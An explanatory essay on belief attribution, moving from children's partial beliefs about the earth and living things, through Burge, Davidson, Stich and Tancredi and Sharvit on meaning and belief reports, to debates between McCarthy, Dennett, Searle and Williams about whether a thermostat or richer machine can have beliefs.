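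Drawings may make children look more coherent by distorting what they think. In research that Nobes and colleagues describe, the same children drew the earth and chose a plastic model of it two weeks apart, and most children's drawings had little or nothing to do with the models they chose. Many whose drawings suggested a flat or hollow earth picked the ball. A child who firmly believes that she lives inside a hollow earth should not lose that belief in two weeks. For many children, the most likely explanation is that they had heard that the earth is a ball, believed it up to a point, and had not worked out what follows.

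### When the answers fit no single model

When Vosniadou asked children about gravity, for example, she showed them a picture of a man standing at the bottom of the earth. Of the six-year-olds, 30% said that he would fall. The interviewer then asked where a ball would go if the man let go of it, and 75% said that it would fall away from the earth. So at least 45% said that the ball would fall but didn't say that the man would.

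The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Gradual Belief Change in Children* (1999) that there is often no yes-or-no answer to questions like whether such a child believes that the earth is a ball with people standing all around it. His main examples are two other things that psychologists study in small children: how they come to understand that things continue to exist when out of sight, and that other people can have false beliefs. He thinks big changes like these are unlikely to happen in an instant, so children must often spend some time between not understanding and understanding.

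Schwitzgebel's account of belief builds on that of the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle. On this view, to believe something is to have a large cluster of dispositions, which are tendencies to act or react in certain ways in certain circumstances. Someone who believes that the earth is a ball with people all around it tends to say so when asked and to pick the ball over the disc. She also expects a traveller who goes straight on to come back to where he started, and things dropped in Australia to land in Australia. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to have certain experiences and draw certain inferences, as well as to act, so a tendency to feel surprised at a picture of the earth's edge would count too.

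Most adults have nearly all of these dispositions, so they simply do believe that the earth is round. The child who lets the ball fall off has some and lacks others. Schwitzgebel would say that it is not quite right to describe her either as believing it or as failing to believe it. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he says that in such cases a careful speaker refrains from simply attributing or denying the belief. The speaker can still report that the child calls the earth round, picks the ball, and keeps the man on the earth but lets his ball fall off.

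Being in between believing and not believing is different from guessing. A child who picks answers at random has hardly any of the relevant dispositions, and so doesn't even partly believe that the earth is round. More than two thirds of the youngest children in London said that the sky was only on top of the earth, so they were not just guessing about it.

Many psychologists would describe the mixed child differently, separating competence (what a child knows) from performance (what she manages to show in a task). On this view, she may fully believe that the earth is a ball but fail to express it because the wording confuses her, because she forgets part of the question, or because she has trouble suppressing a habitual first answer, as in the earlier discussion of the sun and "alive".

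The astronomers are a clear case of this. They had the belief, but a bad questionnaire kept them from expressing it. Schwitzgebel can agree, because the dispositions he describes hold only if nothing interferes, and a baffling question interferes. The two views imply different results once the obstacle is removed. If the child believed all along that the earth is round, she should get nearly every answer right when the questions are clear and she has enough time. If she is in between believing it and not, some answers will improve and others will stay wrong however well the interviewer asks. The London results look more like the second case. The questions were short and the models were on the table, but about a third of the eight-year-olds still said that you could fall off or that the sky was only on top.

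Philosophers who take beliefs to be representations stored in the mind object to Schwitzgebel's account. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer his claim that their view would require a plain yes or no about whether someone believes something, and argue that stored representations explain psychological findings that dispositions do not. Moore and Botterill's *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) rejects his attempt to improve on Ryle. In the child's case, a defender of representations could say that she has stored both "the earth is a ball" and "loose things fall down", and that a question about a man brings up one and a question about a ball the other. Vosniadou similarly thinks that children at first memorise the scientific model without connecting it to their own, and use the two models for different questions.

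That explains why the answers differ, which a list of dispositions does not. But if the child has stored the sentence "the earth is a ball" and uses it only when somebody asks about the earth's shape, we still have to decide whether that counts as believing it. Schwitzgebel's answer, that it partly does, seems the most accurate one available.

An interviewer could also ask her why the ball falls off when the man doesn't. If she says at once that she got it wrong and the ball would land by his feet, she probably had the belief already and made a slip. If she says that the man has heavy boots on, she has probably never considered the two thoughts together, and the question may have created whatever she believes about the ball afterward.

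## Adults who misunderstand a word they use

A man may talk about his arthritis for years without knowing that arthritis affects only the joints. Unlike a small child, he knows that doctors understand the word better than he does, and he accepts the correction when a doctor corrects him. Some philosophers think that, because he would accept it, he has had beliefs about arthritis all along, including a false one.

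### Arthritis in the thigh

In *Individualism and the mental*, the philosopher Tyler Burge (1979) built a three-step argument on a patient who misunderstands the word "arthritis". The man is rational and speaks English well. He believes correctly that he has had arthritis for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have arthritis than liver cancer. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh, and tells his doctor so. The doctor replies that this can't be right, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up his view, and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

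In the second step, Burge imagines the same man in a different community. Up to the moment when he speaks to the doctor, he has the same body, feels the same pains, and hears and says the same words. But in this community, doctors, dictionary writers and informed laymen also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including ones outside the joints. The philosopher Henry Jackman calls this wider class of ailments "tharthritis".

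In the third step, Burge concludes that the man in the imagined community probably has no beliefs about arthritis. His word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis, he has no other word that does, and it is hard to see how he could have learned the concept. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he believes that he has tharthritis in his thigh, and he may well be right.

So the same words express a false belief in one community and a belief that could be true in the other, although nothing inside the man differs. Burge concludes that what someone believes depends partly on his social surroundings, in this case on the public meaning of a word. The man's beliefs in the two communities would have differed even if he had died as he finished his sentence, so the difference doesn't depend on the doctor correcting him.

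The third step depends on readers agreeing about how to describe the patient, so the argument is not a proof. *Social Externalism and Conceptual Falsehood* sets out a rival description, on which his belief about his thigh was not a belief about arthritis before the doctor corrected him. A problem with this description is that he uses the same word for the trouble in his fingers. If his word didn't mean arthritis then, he didn't believe that he had arthritis in his fingers either, yet his doctor would surely say that he had been right about that for years.

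### Why the doctor's meaning counts

The patient lets his doctor settle what "arthritis" applies to. This readiness to be corrected about a word is called deference, and most people defer about many words. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still expects "elm" to apply to whatever a forester would call an elm. *Semantic Norms and Temporal Externalism* holds that other people's usage affects what a speaker means because she implicitly takes it to.

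If that is right, a speaker could also opt out of a word's usual meaning. Suppose a man tells his doctor that he calls any ache in his limbs arthritis and doesn't care what doctors call it. If he then says he has arthritis in his thigh, the doctor has no reason to think him wrong, because he means only that his thigh aches.

### Davidson's objection

Davidson thought that the patient's error is about a word, because of how he thought people understand each other. In *First Person Authority*, he imagines two people with no common language, left alone to learn to communicate. The speaker's best course is to apply his sounds consistently to things his hearer can also see. If the hearer can interpret him at all, his words generally mean what he intends them to mean. It makes no difference whether he is speaking his native language, because no other speaker of it is there to disagree with him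 about its words.

On this view, the patient intends "arthritis" to cover the trouble in his thigh, which he may well have. His false belief is that other English speakers use the word as he does. The man who said "connive" for "conspire" made the same kind of mistake. In *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, Davidson (1985) gives further examples, such as "We're all cremated equal". Hearers easily understand what the speaker intended, and nobody credits him with a belief about cremation.

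Davidson thought that beliefs depend partly on things outside the head. In *Knowing One's Own Mind*, the companion essay to *First Person Authority*, he imagines that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact replica. The replica walks to his house and seems to greet his friends. Davidson denies that it means anything by "house", because it has never learned the word. He therefore agrees with Burge that two physically identical beings can differ in what they think, but Davidson and Burge disagree about whether a difference in how other people use a word is enough to make them differ.

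Burge's reply relies on how the patient responds to the doctor's correction. If he had only used the wrong word, we would expect him to protest that the doctor has misunderstood him. The man who said "cremated" would protest at once, because he can say that he meant "created". The patient has no better word to offer and doesn't look for one. He gives up the belief and wonders what is wrong with his leg.

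That is good evidence for Burge, though it doesn't settle the matter. A speaker who only then adopts his doctor's usage will also stop saying that he has arthritis in his thigh, because the sentence is false on his new usage. How he describes his earlier belief is better evidence. Most patients would probably say something like "I thought it was arthritis, but I was wrong," which fits Burge's account. Davidson's account would fit a patient who said "I only meant that it was the same sort of pain."

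Both philosophers can agree that the patient came in believing that his thigh had the same disease as his fingers. Reporting this belief doesn't require the word "arthritis", and the belief explains why he was worried. He can also keep it after learning what the word means, since he can still ask the doctor whether the two pains have one cause.

### Does a young child defer enough?

Children defer to adults about names from early on. A three-year-old who calls a wolf a dog will usually accept "wolf" from her father without arguing. If children defer in the same way about "alive", Burge's argument applies to them. A child who says that clouds are alive would then have a false belief about clouds, no matter how little she understood about what life is. This would count against Carey's view that such beliefs can be true.

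But a child who gives way to an adult about clouds isn't necessarily deferring to him about what the word means. She may have changed her mind about clouds or only want to please him. And some children don't give way. Del argued back about the dead leaves, and Eliza was still puzzled about chairs after her mother had explained.

An interviewer could test for deference by telling a child, without mentioning clouds, that grown-ups call something alive only if it grows and needs food. A child who defers should then revise her answers about clouds, the wind and trees together, and say that she had been wrong. A child who insists that clouds are alive because they move is relying on her own reason for calling things alive. One such answer wouldn't prove much, since a stubborn adult may argue with his doctor before he gives in.

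It is also unclear which usage the child would defer to. The American parents whom Leddon and her colleagues recorded hardly ever called a plant alive. A child who defers to her parents' everyday talk may end up with a meaning close to "active", while one who defers to what they would say if she asked them whether trees are alive gets the biological meaning. The patient did not have this problem, because his doctor and any dictionary agreed on what his word meant.

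Some real communities differ in the way Burge's two do. A six-year-old girl in Chicago and one in Chenalhó may both call the sun alive, perhaps for the same reason. If both defer to their communities about what "alive" means, the girl in Chicago has a false belief, while the girl in Chenalhó agrees with a community that counts the sun as alive. This wouldn't surprise Burge, but it gives little help to a psychologist who wants to predict whether each girl thinks the sun grows, because the psychologist needs to know what else the girls believe about the sun.

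Burge's argument seems to fit a nine-year-old who has had lessons on living things and knows there is a right answer she might have missed. It fits Eliza at three much less well, because she had no idea that anyone else meant something different by "dead", and it took more than one correction to show her.

### Mrs T and President McKinley

Deference alone can't be enough, because a person may defer to others about a word while understanding almost nothing of it. In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of his book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (1983) describes Mrs T, who worked for his family when he was a child. She was young when an assassin killed President William McKinley in 1901, and the news shocked her deeply. In her sixties she still often told the story and explained how the killing had affected the politics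 of the day.

A woman Stich knew began to lose her memory in her seventies, although her reasoning seemed as sharp as before. She forgot where she had left her knitting, then how the Senate differs from the House, and later what a president does. Some weeks before her death she could still say that McKinley had been assassinated, but when Stich asked whether McKinley was alive or dead, she didn't remember. She couldn't say what an assassination is, whether an assassinated person dies, what dying is, or whether she had died herself. When Stich asked about McKinley again, she repeated that he was assassinated.

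Stich reports that nearly everyone he has asked denies that Mrs. T still believed that McKinley was assassinated. He uses this judgement against the theory that two people have the same belief if their brain states would interact in the same way with other states, with what they perceive and with what they do. He simplifies her illness by supposing that it only erased memories, and he pictures each belief as a sentence on a tiny screen in the brain. At the end, her screen is nearly blank but still shows "McKinley was assassinated". If the erased sentences came back, this one would combine with them as it used to and lead her to conclude that McKinley is dead. The theory therefore implies that she never lost the belief, which Stich thinks is wrong.

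Her case also limits what Burge's argument can establish. "Assassinated" kept its public meaning throughout her illness, and she might have accepted any correction about it. If deference to public meaning were all that mattered, she would still have had her old belief. Burge's patient differs from her because Burge deliberately gave him many true beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it in his wrists and ankles.

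Healthy people repeat isolated sentences too. Stich thinks that when his eight-year-old son says that E = mc², he has a radically different belief from the one the boy would express with the same words after ten years of physics. For his belief to change, the boy has to acquire other sentences, but the way this one could combine with them need not change.

### Comparing the believer with ourselves

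In the next chapter of the book, *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich explains such judgements with a theory of what people do when they attribute beliefs. A man who says "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury" first claims that Andrea has a belief. He then performs a little skit by uttering "lead floats on mercury" without asserting it. He claims that Andrea's state is similar to the one that would normally lead him to say those words sincerely. Attributing a belief therefore means comparing someone else's state with one that we have or might have.

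Stich distinguishes three main respects in which two such states can be similar:

- **Causal pattern**: they would interact similarly with perception, action and other mental states.
- **Surrounding beliefs**: they sit among similar beliefs. Stich calls this ideological similarity.
- **Reference**: the words in which the two people express them stand for the same things. Stich allows that the history of a word and the usage of the speaker's community can both help to settle this, and credits Burge for the point about the community.

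Mrs T's state kept its causal pattern but lost nearly all the related beliefs that had surrounded it. As it became less similar to ours, it became less accurate to say that she believed that McKinley was assassinated. The belief did not end on any particular day. Stich answers the objection that one either believes something or doesn't by pointing out that cups and couches have no natural boundaries either. One could build a series of objects that starts with a clear example of a couch and gets less couchlike with each step.

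How alike two things must be to count as very similar depends on the situation. A casual visitor to a gallery may call two portraits very similar even if only one sitter wears earrings. An expert in the gallery's laboratory who calls a forgery very similar to the original means that the earrings match too. Stich makes the same point about belief by imagining two quiz-show producers choosing a question for a girl called Alice, whom they don't want to win the grand prize. One suggests asking what E equals in Einstein's equation. The other objects that she knows that E = mc². The objection sounds right, because all that matters to the producers is whether Alice can produce the answer. But if somebody needed her to solve a problem with the equation, we would deny that she believes it.

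Stich describes a situation that has the same effect for Mrs T. She sees Mr T wired to a chair, apparently receiving painful electric shocks. An experimenter tells her that she can stop the shocks by pressing a red button if McKinley was assassinated and a green one if he wasn't. She rushes to the red button. Stich thinks we can hardly avoid saying that she does so because she believes that McKinley was assassinated.

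The example shows that our way of talking shifts, but we can describe Mrs T's beliefs more cautiously. She could choose the right button by matching the experimenter's words to the sentence she remembers, and could do so just as well if it contained a made-up word. She certainly believes that the buttons control the shocks, and she holds "McKinley was assassinated" true, in Davidson's sense. It doesn't follow that she has any belief about how a president died.

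Schwitzgebel would also place her between believing and not believing, but his account compares her with a list of tendencies that typically go with the belief, while Stich's compares her with whoever is reporting her belief. Oddly, on Stich's account, a five-year-old's report that a friend thinks clouds are alive may be more accurate than the same report from an adult, because the five-year-old's own state is more like the friend's. Stich does allow that people accept looser matches when the believer is a child or comes from a distant culture.

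Stich also rejects the question of what the content of the child's belief really is. He thinks the question makes no sense until somebody defines "content", because ascribing content to a belief is only describing it in a certain way. An adult's description of the belief can be better or worse for a given purpose. Even if he is right, someone who wants to know what the child will say about fire, or whether she will water a plant, needs to know more than which adult sentence comes closest to her belief.

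### What 150 people said

Stich relied on his own sense of what people would say and on informally asking people he knew. In *Empirical Evidence Regarding the Folk Psychological Concept of Belief*, Claire Hewson put one of his other examples to 150 people, most of them by email. Tom, a young American, has heard a few facts about President Eisenhower, always under the nickname "Ike". Dick, a young man in Victorian England, has heard the same facts about a different politician with the same nickname. Each says of Ike, "He was some kind of politician who played golf a lot." Stich expected most people to say that Tom and Dick have different beliefs, because they are talking about different men.

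Hewson also wrote a story about identical twins, Sam and Jim. Sara sees Jim walk past and takes him for Sam, while Jane, somewhere else, sees Sam. Both women think, "there goes Sam". In one version, both women know Sam. In the other, Jane has never met Sam and has always used the name "Sam" for Jim. Each participant read one Ike story and one twins story, and said whether the two people in each story had the same belief. The table gives percentages for the plain form of the question.

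| Story | Same belief | Different beliefs | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ike, stressing how the two men differ (Stich's version) | 40 | 37 | 23 |
| Ike, stressing how they are alike | 41 | 22 | 37 |
| Twins, both women know Sam | 69 | 14 | 17 |
| Twins, Jane's "Sam" is normally Jim | 44 | 40 | 16 |

Participants were almost evenly split on Stich's own version of the Ike story. Asking other participants to classify the beliefs for the purpose of predicting behaviour made no significant difference. Hewson concludes that people tend to classify beliefs by what goes on inside the believer rather than by what the belief is about.

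The split over Ike is evidence against Stich's claim about what most people would say, but the case of the twins is weaker evidence for her conclusion. She counts Sara's belief as being about Jim, because Jim caused it. Most people would say that Sara has a false belief about Sam. If so, both women who know Sam believe the same thing about the same man, and the 69% who called the beliefs the same were right on any theory. When Jane normally used "Sam" to refer to Jim, that figure fell to 44%, as one would expect if people do care whom a belief is about.

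Hewson didn't test the case of Mrs T, but some of her participants' comments support what Stich says about it. Many who thought Tom and Dick had different beliefs explained that golf had different conventions in the two men's cultures, so the men would have different ideas about it. A substantial number said they couldn't answer without knowing what else the men believed. So people seem to take surrounding beliefs into account, as Stich claimed, even where he was wrong about their verdict. His claim that nearly everyone denies that Mrs T has the belief remains plausible, but he gives no numbers for it.

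### Hal's prime numbers

Burge's patient has only a vague idea of arthritis, and Mrs T no longer understands the word she uses. A speaker can also give a word an exact meaning of his own. In *Belief or consequences*, Tancredi and Sharvit (2022) imagine a man, Hal, who thinks a number is prime if and only if it is one less than a cube. For everybody else, a prime number has exactly two factors, itself and 1. Hal says that 26 is prime. He has correctly calculated that 26 = 3³ − 1, and he also knows that 26 has exactly four factors (1, 2, 13 and 26).

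A speaker who knows all this can truly say, "Hal believes 26 is prime, but he does not believe 26 is PRIME." She does not contradict herself, because she uses the first "prime" as Hal understands it and the second, which the capitals mark as stressed, as she understands it. Tancredi and Sharvit call the reading that follows the believer's understanding *de translato*. They treat each speaker as having her own language, so neither reading depends on a public meaning that exists apart from individual speakers.

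Their rule for belief reports is about inference. A report that someone believes a certain thing is true if the person making the report could infer that thing after accepting, for the sake of argument, something that the believer believes. She may add premises from her own beliefs, as long as the conclusion doesn't follow from those alone. The inference has this form, where P and Q are properties and *a* is whatever the belief is about:

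1. *a* is P. (The believer thinks so, and the reporter accepts it for the sake of argument.)
2. Everything that is P is Q. (The reporter accepts this.)
3. So *a* is Q.

Someone who reports another person's beliefs may rely partly on their own. For example, a schoolgirl called Mary writes on a test that 2 + 2 = 1 + 4 and that 1 + 4 = 7. Her teacher can say that Mary believes that 2 + 2 = 7, which follows from her two answers. He can also say that she believes that 2 + 2 = 5, if he accepts her first answer for the sake of argument and adds his own knowledge that 1 + 4 = 5.

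For Hal, it helps to write "Hal-prime" for "one less than a cube". The report that he believes 26 is prime, in his own sense, is easy to justify:

1. Hal believes that 26 is Hal-prime, and the reporter accepts this for the sake of argument.
2. Everything that is Hal-prime is Hal-prime.
3. So 26 is Hal-prime.

To justify the report that Hal believes 26 is PRIME, the reporter would have to reach the conclusion that 26 has exactly two factors:

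1. Hal believes that 26 is Hal-prime, and the reporter accepts this for the sake of argument.
2. She now needs the premise that everything one less than a cube has exactly two factors. She rejects it, because 26 itself is a counterexample.
3. She could start instead from Hal's belief that 26 has exactly four factors. Then she would need the premise that everything with four factors has exactly two, which is absurd.

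Nothing else we know about Hal would lead her to that conclusion. So he doesn't believe that 26 is PRIME, and both halves of the sentence are true.

A listener who hears Hal talk only about 7 can't tell that he means something unusual by "prime". Hal will call 7 prime because it equals 2³ − 1, and everyone will agree with him, just as they agree with a child who calls the earth round but pictures a pancake. No other number is prime in both Hal's sense and the usual one, because x³ − 1 = (x − 1)(x² + x + 1), and both factors are greater than 1 when x is 3 or more.

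Burge would want to know what Hal says when a teacher corrects him. If Hal replies that he must have been wrong about 26, he was deferring, and Burge could say that he falsely believed that 26 was prime in the ordinary sense. The second half of the sentence would then be false. The rule can't settle this disagreement, because the reporter has to decide what Hal means by "prime" before she applies it. The case for interpreting Hal's word in his own sense is stronger than it was for the patient's, because Hal has an exact definition and calculates with it, while the patient had no definition and relied on others to say what arthritis is.

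### Alive, and ALIVE

The same steps apply to a six-year-old who says that clouds are alive. Suppose she means "active". An adult can accept for the sake of argument that clouds are active and report, in her sense of the word, that she believes they are alive. This report is safe, but a listener would learn from it only that clouds meet whatever condition she attaches to the word. An adult who had no idea what she meant could make the same report.

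To report that she believes clouds are ALIVE, as adults use the word, he needs the premise that everything active is a living thing, which he rejects because rivers are active but are not living things. But she may have other beliefs that would make the report true. If she thinks that clouds breathe, for example, he can add the premise that everything that breathes is a living thing. It was therefore useful to ask children whether clouds grow, feed or breathe, because the adult conclusion would follow from any of these beliefs. Since most of the six-year-olds in Chicago who called natural things alive denied that they grow or die, an adult could probably say of many of these children, "She believes clouds are alive, but she doesn't believe they are ALIVE."

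Some of the nine-year-olds said that plants can die but are not alive. An adult accepts that everything that can die is alive, so under Tancredi and Sharvit's rule he can report that such a child believes plants are ALIVE, even though she has just said they are not alive. Leddon, Waxman and Medin might welcome this, because they think the word "alive" hides what children know. Carey could object that the adult has supplied the connection between dying and being alive, which is part of what a child has to learn.

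Carey's objection seems right, but the rule does capture something about how people report beliefs, including beliefs that the believer has never put together. In another example from Tancredi and Sharvit's paper, Pete, a tennis expert, thinks that every six-year-old can learn to play in ten lessons. A woman whose brother has a six-year-old daughter, Ann, can truly tell him that Pete believes Ann can learn in ten lessons, even though Pete has never heard of Ann or thought about her. Similarly, a report that the child believes trees are ALIVE may be true by the rule without telling us how she thinks about trees. To find that out, an interviewer would have to ask her whether something that can die must be alive, and then ask about the tree again.

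## A thermostat said to believe that the room is too cold

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) argued that an ordinary thermostat can have three beliefs, though most people would say it has none. An interviewer can't ask a thermostat about its beliefs, as they could with a child whose meaning was unclear. McCarthy chose such a simple machine partly to provoke people who thought it sloppy to attribute beliefs to machines, and partly because a simple case makes it clearer what the attribution involves.

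### Three beliefs and a goal

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees. It turns the heating on when the temperature falls to 19, turns it off at 21, and changes nothing in between. McCarthy attributes to it the belief "The room is too cold" when it turns the heating on, "The room is too hot" when it turns the heating off, and "The room is OK" in between. He also gives it the goal that the room should be OK. He gives it no beliefs about the weather, its own beliefs, or even whether the heating is on.

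McCarthy thinks it is legitimate to attribute a belief to a machine when the attribution expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The attribution is useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. For a thermostat, he claims mainly that the attribution is legitimate, since anyone can understand the device without attributing beliefs to it.

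Ascribing beliefs is more useful with bigger systems. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, McCarthy wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat that the water was. Neither was mistaken, and the cause was a stuck valve. If a shared computer won't run a user's program, an engineer can ask whether the system believes that the user has used up their quota, and can often check this while knowing little about the system's inner workings.

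To define belief for a machine, McCarthy writes B(s, p) for "when the machine is in state s, it believes the sentence p". The sentence is in a language chosen for our convenience, and the machine need not contain it in any form. He thought it impossible to give one formula for B that would work for every machine. Instead he listed criteria for judging a proposed B:

- The beliefs include obvious consequences of one another and are as consistent as possible.
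- They change in a reasonable way, through observation, communication or inference.
- The machine mostly does what it believes will achieve its goals.
- If it makes assertions, it believes them, unless we have given it a goal that involves lying.
- We attribute as few beliefs as will account for its behaviour and its changes of state. A B that fits a whole family of machines is better than one that fits a single machine.

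Under a good B, a machine can have false beliefs, as long as they are the ones we would expect it to have. More than one B may be reasonably good, so McCarthy adds that a machine believes p only if it believes p under every reasonably good B.

### Is it about the room or the strip?

Many thermostats contain a strip made of two metals that expand at different rates. As the room cools, the strip bends and closes a switch. We could propose a rival B on which the thermostat believes "The strip is bent" and has the goal of keeping the strip straight. This rival does well on most of the criteria, since the belief comes from something like observation and turning on the heating does straighten the strip. If both proposals are reasonably good, then by McCarthy's rule the thermostat believes neither sentence, because neither appears in both proposals.

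His preference for a B that fits a family of machines helps a little. "The room is too cold" also fits thermostats that have an electronic sensor instead of a strip, but so does "The air around the thermostat is too cold".

When the thermostat is wrong depends on whether its belief is about the room, the nearby air or the strip. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) imagines telling a child that a candle held under a thermostat will fool it into thinking that the room is too hot. The candle fools it only if its belief is about the room, since the nearby air and the strip really are too hot. On the crude principle of charity, we would choose the strip, because the thermostat would then hardly ever be wrong. We say that the candle fools it because of our own purpose in buying it, which was to heat a room.

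McCarthy concedes part of this. He says we need not credit the thermostat with the concept of "too cold", because the structure of the sentence belongs to our language. He also compares finding a good B to breaking a cipher. A long coded message almost never has two sensible solutions, but a very short one may. The thermostat has only three states, so it is like a very short message.

### Dennett's intentional stance

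In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguishes several ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will work as designed, as most people do when they set an alarm clock. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

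Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in abundance with this strategy is a believer in the fullest sense. A critic might object that a lectern would then believe it is at the centre of the civilised world and want to stay there, since it does stay there. Dennett answers that we learn nothing new about the lectern by using the strategy, because we already knew it wouldn't move and invented beliefs to match.

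He also denies that beliefs exist only for observers too ignorant to use physics. He imagines Martians who can use physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers during a phone call to order 500 shares. The Martians would still miss a real pattern if they didn't see that countless other movements, by the stockbroker or someone else, would have placed the same order.

A thermostat's behavior has much less of a pattern. Dennett thinks that even "The room is too cold" credits it with too much, because it has no concept of heat. He suggests replacing the words with letters, so that the thermostat believes only that the A is too F, and that it should do K to change this. The same mechanism could be connected to other equipment to control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, and A would then be the tank or the train.

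### Adding an eye, an ear and some geography

Dennett's answer to the problem of content is to give the device more connections to the world. He lists the additions without saying which interpretation each one excludes, but we can work through them in order:

| Addition | What can now happen | Interpretation that no longer fits |
|---|---|---|
| An eye that picks out huddled, shivering people | The device goes into its "too F" state while the strip is straight | The strip is bent |
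| An ear, so that people can tell it how cold it is | It goes into that state because someone says that the far corner is freezing | The air around the thermostat is too cold |
| Some facts about geography | It works out that an empty house in Winnipeg in December is probably cold | The people here are shivering |
| The ability to choose and buy fuel and to check the weather stripping | It responds by looking for draughts | The tank is too empty, or the train is too slow |

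The third interpretation in the table became possible only when the device got its eye, so an addition can introduce a new interpretation as well as exclude old ones. But together, the additions leave fewer and fewer interpretations. The original thermostat could be moved to a water tank without any change inside it. The new device would either go into a different state there or stop working properly, because the tank has no people, draughts or fuel dealers. Dennett says that eventually we cannot imagine anywhere else the device would work, and we then say that it has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

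He adds that only one interpretation may be left in practice, though others always remain in principle. One could still say that the device believes "Either the strip is bent, or the eye has picked out a huddled shape, or someone has said that it is cold", and so on. This fits everything the device does. But it gets longer with each new sensor, while "The room is too cold" does not, so McCarthy's preference for economy counts against it.

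The candle example gives a better reason for saying that the new device's belief is about the room. The simple thermostat has nothing to check its strip against. If the new device registers a warm strip but detects people shivering, it can discount the strip and keep the heating on. It is then using the strip as evidence about something else, most obviously the room. This reason comes from how the device works, not only from why we bought it.

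Psychologists who asked children whether clouds grow or can die were also ruling out interpretations. But a child may already connect being alive with growing, in which case the question only reveals that connection. A simple thermostat has no further connections for more questions to reveal.

Dennett sees no point in the series at which the device suddenly starts to represent the world. He thinks even the plain thermostat represents it minimally, while a person represents it very richly.

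### Does this make belief too cheap?

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) rejects McCarthy's claim that a thermostat has beliefs. Searle says the study of the mind starts from such facts as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false. Beliefs can be nervous, dogmatic or hesitant, and in his view a piece of metal on the wall is not even a candidate for having them. If it were, telephones and light switches would have beliefs too, and we would have to conclude that "the mind is everywhere". Searle admits that he is asserting this without argument, but he does explain that we find it natural to speak of tools as if they had purposes of their own because they serve ours.

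McCarthy replied that he had never meant that all machines have beliefs. He thought we should attribute beliefs to a system only where this is the best way to express what someone knows about it, and where the beliefs meet his criteria. In his 1979 paper he had said that it is hard to attribute beliefs to cars, although they are far more complex than thermostats. He compared counting thermostats among the things that have beliefs to counting 0 and 1 among the numbers. Nobody would need numbers if all collections had at most one member, but a theory of numbers would be worse without 0 and 1.

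The comparison is a good reason to let a theory cover thermostats, but it doesn't show that they have beliefs in the sense that people do. The fact that a child easily understands the remark about the candle doesn't show this either, because Searle can call the remark a figure of speech.

Jonathan Bennett suggests a stricter test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different signals, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. In each case, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A plain thermostat fails this test, because one strip and one switch explain everything it does. The device with the eye and the fuel dealer might pass. This seems the best way to avoid attributing belief too easily without simply declaring, as Searle does, which things have beliefs.

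Searle would not accept the richer device either. In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols. He does this so well that his written answers could pass for a native speaker's. Searle then puts the room inside a robot. Some of the symbols now come from a camera and others move the robot's legs, but the man doesn't know this and still understands none of them. Searle concludes that sensors and movement add no understanding. Defenders of the robot answer that the man is only one part of it, and that the beliefs belong to the whole robot. Searle replies that the man could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head, and would still not understand Chinese.

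That reply works better against the claim that a machine understands Chinese than against the claim that it believes a room is cold. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions that a robot might have beliefs on the level of a dog's without understanding any human language. The man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether such a robot believes anything.

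### A machine that can only print what it registers

*Deciding to Believe* (Bernard Williams, 1970) is mainly about why nobody can believe something just by choosing to, but it also discusses a machine that gathers information and prints it out. People can keep a belief to themselves, and can assert what they don't believe. The machine can do neither, because it prints whatever it registers. Williams therefore denies that it has beliefs. He is still willing to say that it knows things, because he doubts that knowledge is belief with something added.

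A thermostat also cannot withhold its signal or send a false one. Whenever it is in its "too cold" state, it signals the furnace. McCarthy recognises that people can believe something without saying it, and remarks that he may think you thick-headed and be too polite to say so. His criteria allow for a similar gap between belief and signal in a machine with a goal that involves lying, but the thermostat has only one goal, so no other goal can compete with it.

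An engineer could easily separate the thermostat's state from its signal by making it delay the signal while electricity is expensive, but hardly anyone would think that a timer had turned the state into a belief. And if having beliefs required being able to assert what one doesn't believe, dogs would have none, and perhaps neither would a toddler too young to lie. Williams's point is more convincing if it requires only that a belief can affect behaviour in more than one way, and that it remains when one of those ways is blocked. Dennett's richer device meets this condition, because it can still order fuel and look for draughts when its line to the furnace is cut.

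### Being wrong and knowing what it is to be wrong

Davidson (1975) set a higher standard for belief in *Thought and Talk*. He argues that a believer must understand that a belief can be mistaken, which requires the idea of a difference between what someone takes to be so and what is so. He thinks that only creatures who interpret one another's speech can have this idea. One of his examples is a dog that chases a squirrel into the woods and barks up the wrong tree. Davidson argues that the dog believes nothing, though it is natural to say that it believes the squirrel is in that tree.

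In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson uses surprise to explain the requirement. A man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket, and finds the pocket empty, is surprised because he is aware that his belief was false. The thermostat over the candle is in the wrong state for the room, but only we can notice this. Even the richer device, when it discounts the strip, may go from one state to another without any idea that it had been wrong. Davidson doesn't think dogs must have beliefs because we have no better way to predict what they do. Someone who had never heard of heat-seeking missiles might have no better explanation of one than that it wants to hit the aeroplane, but that wouldn't mean the missile had a desire.

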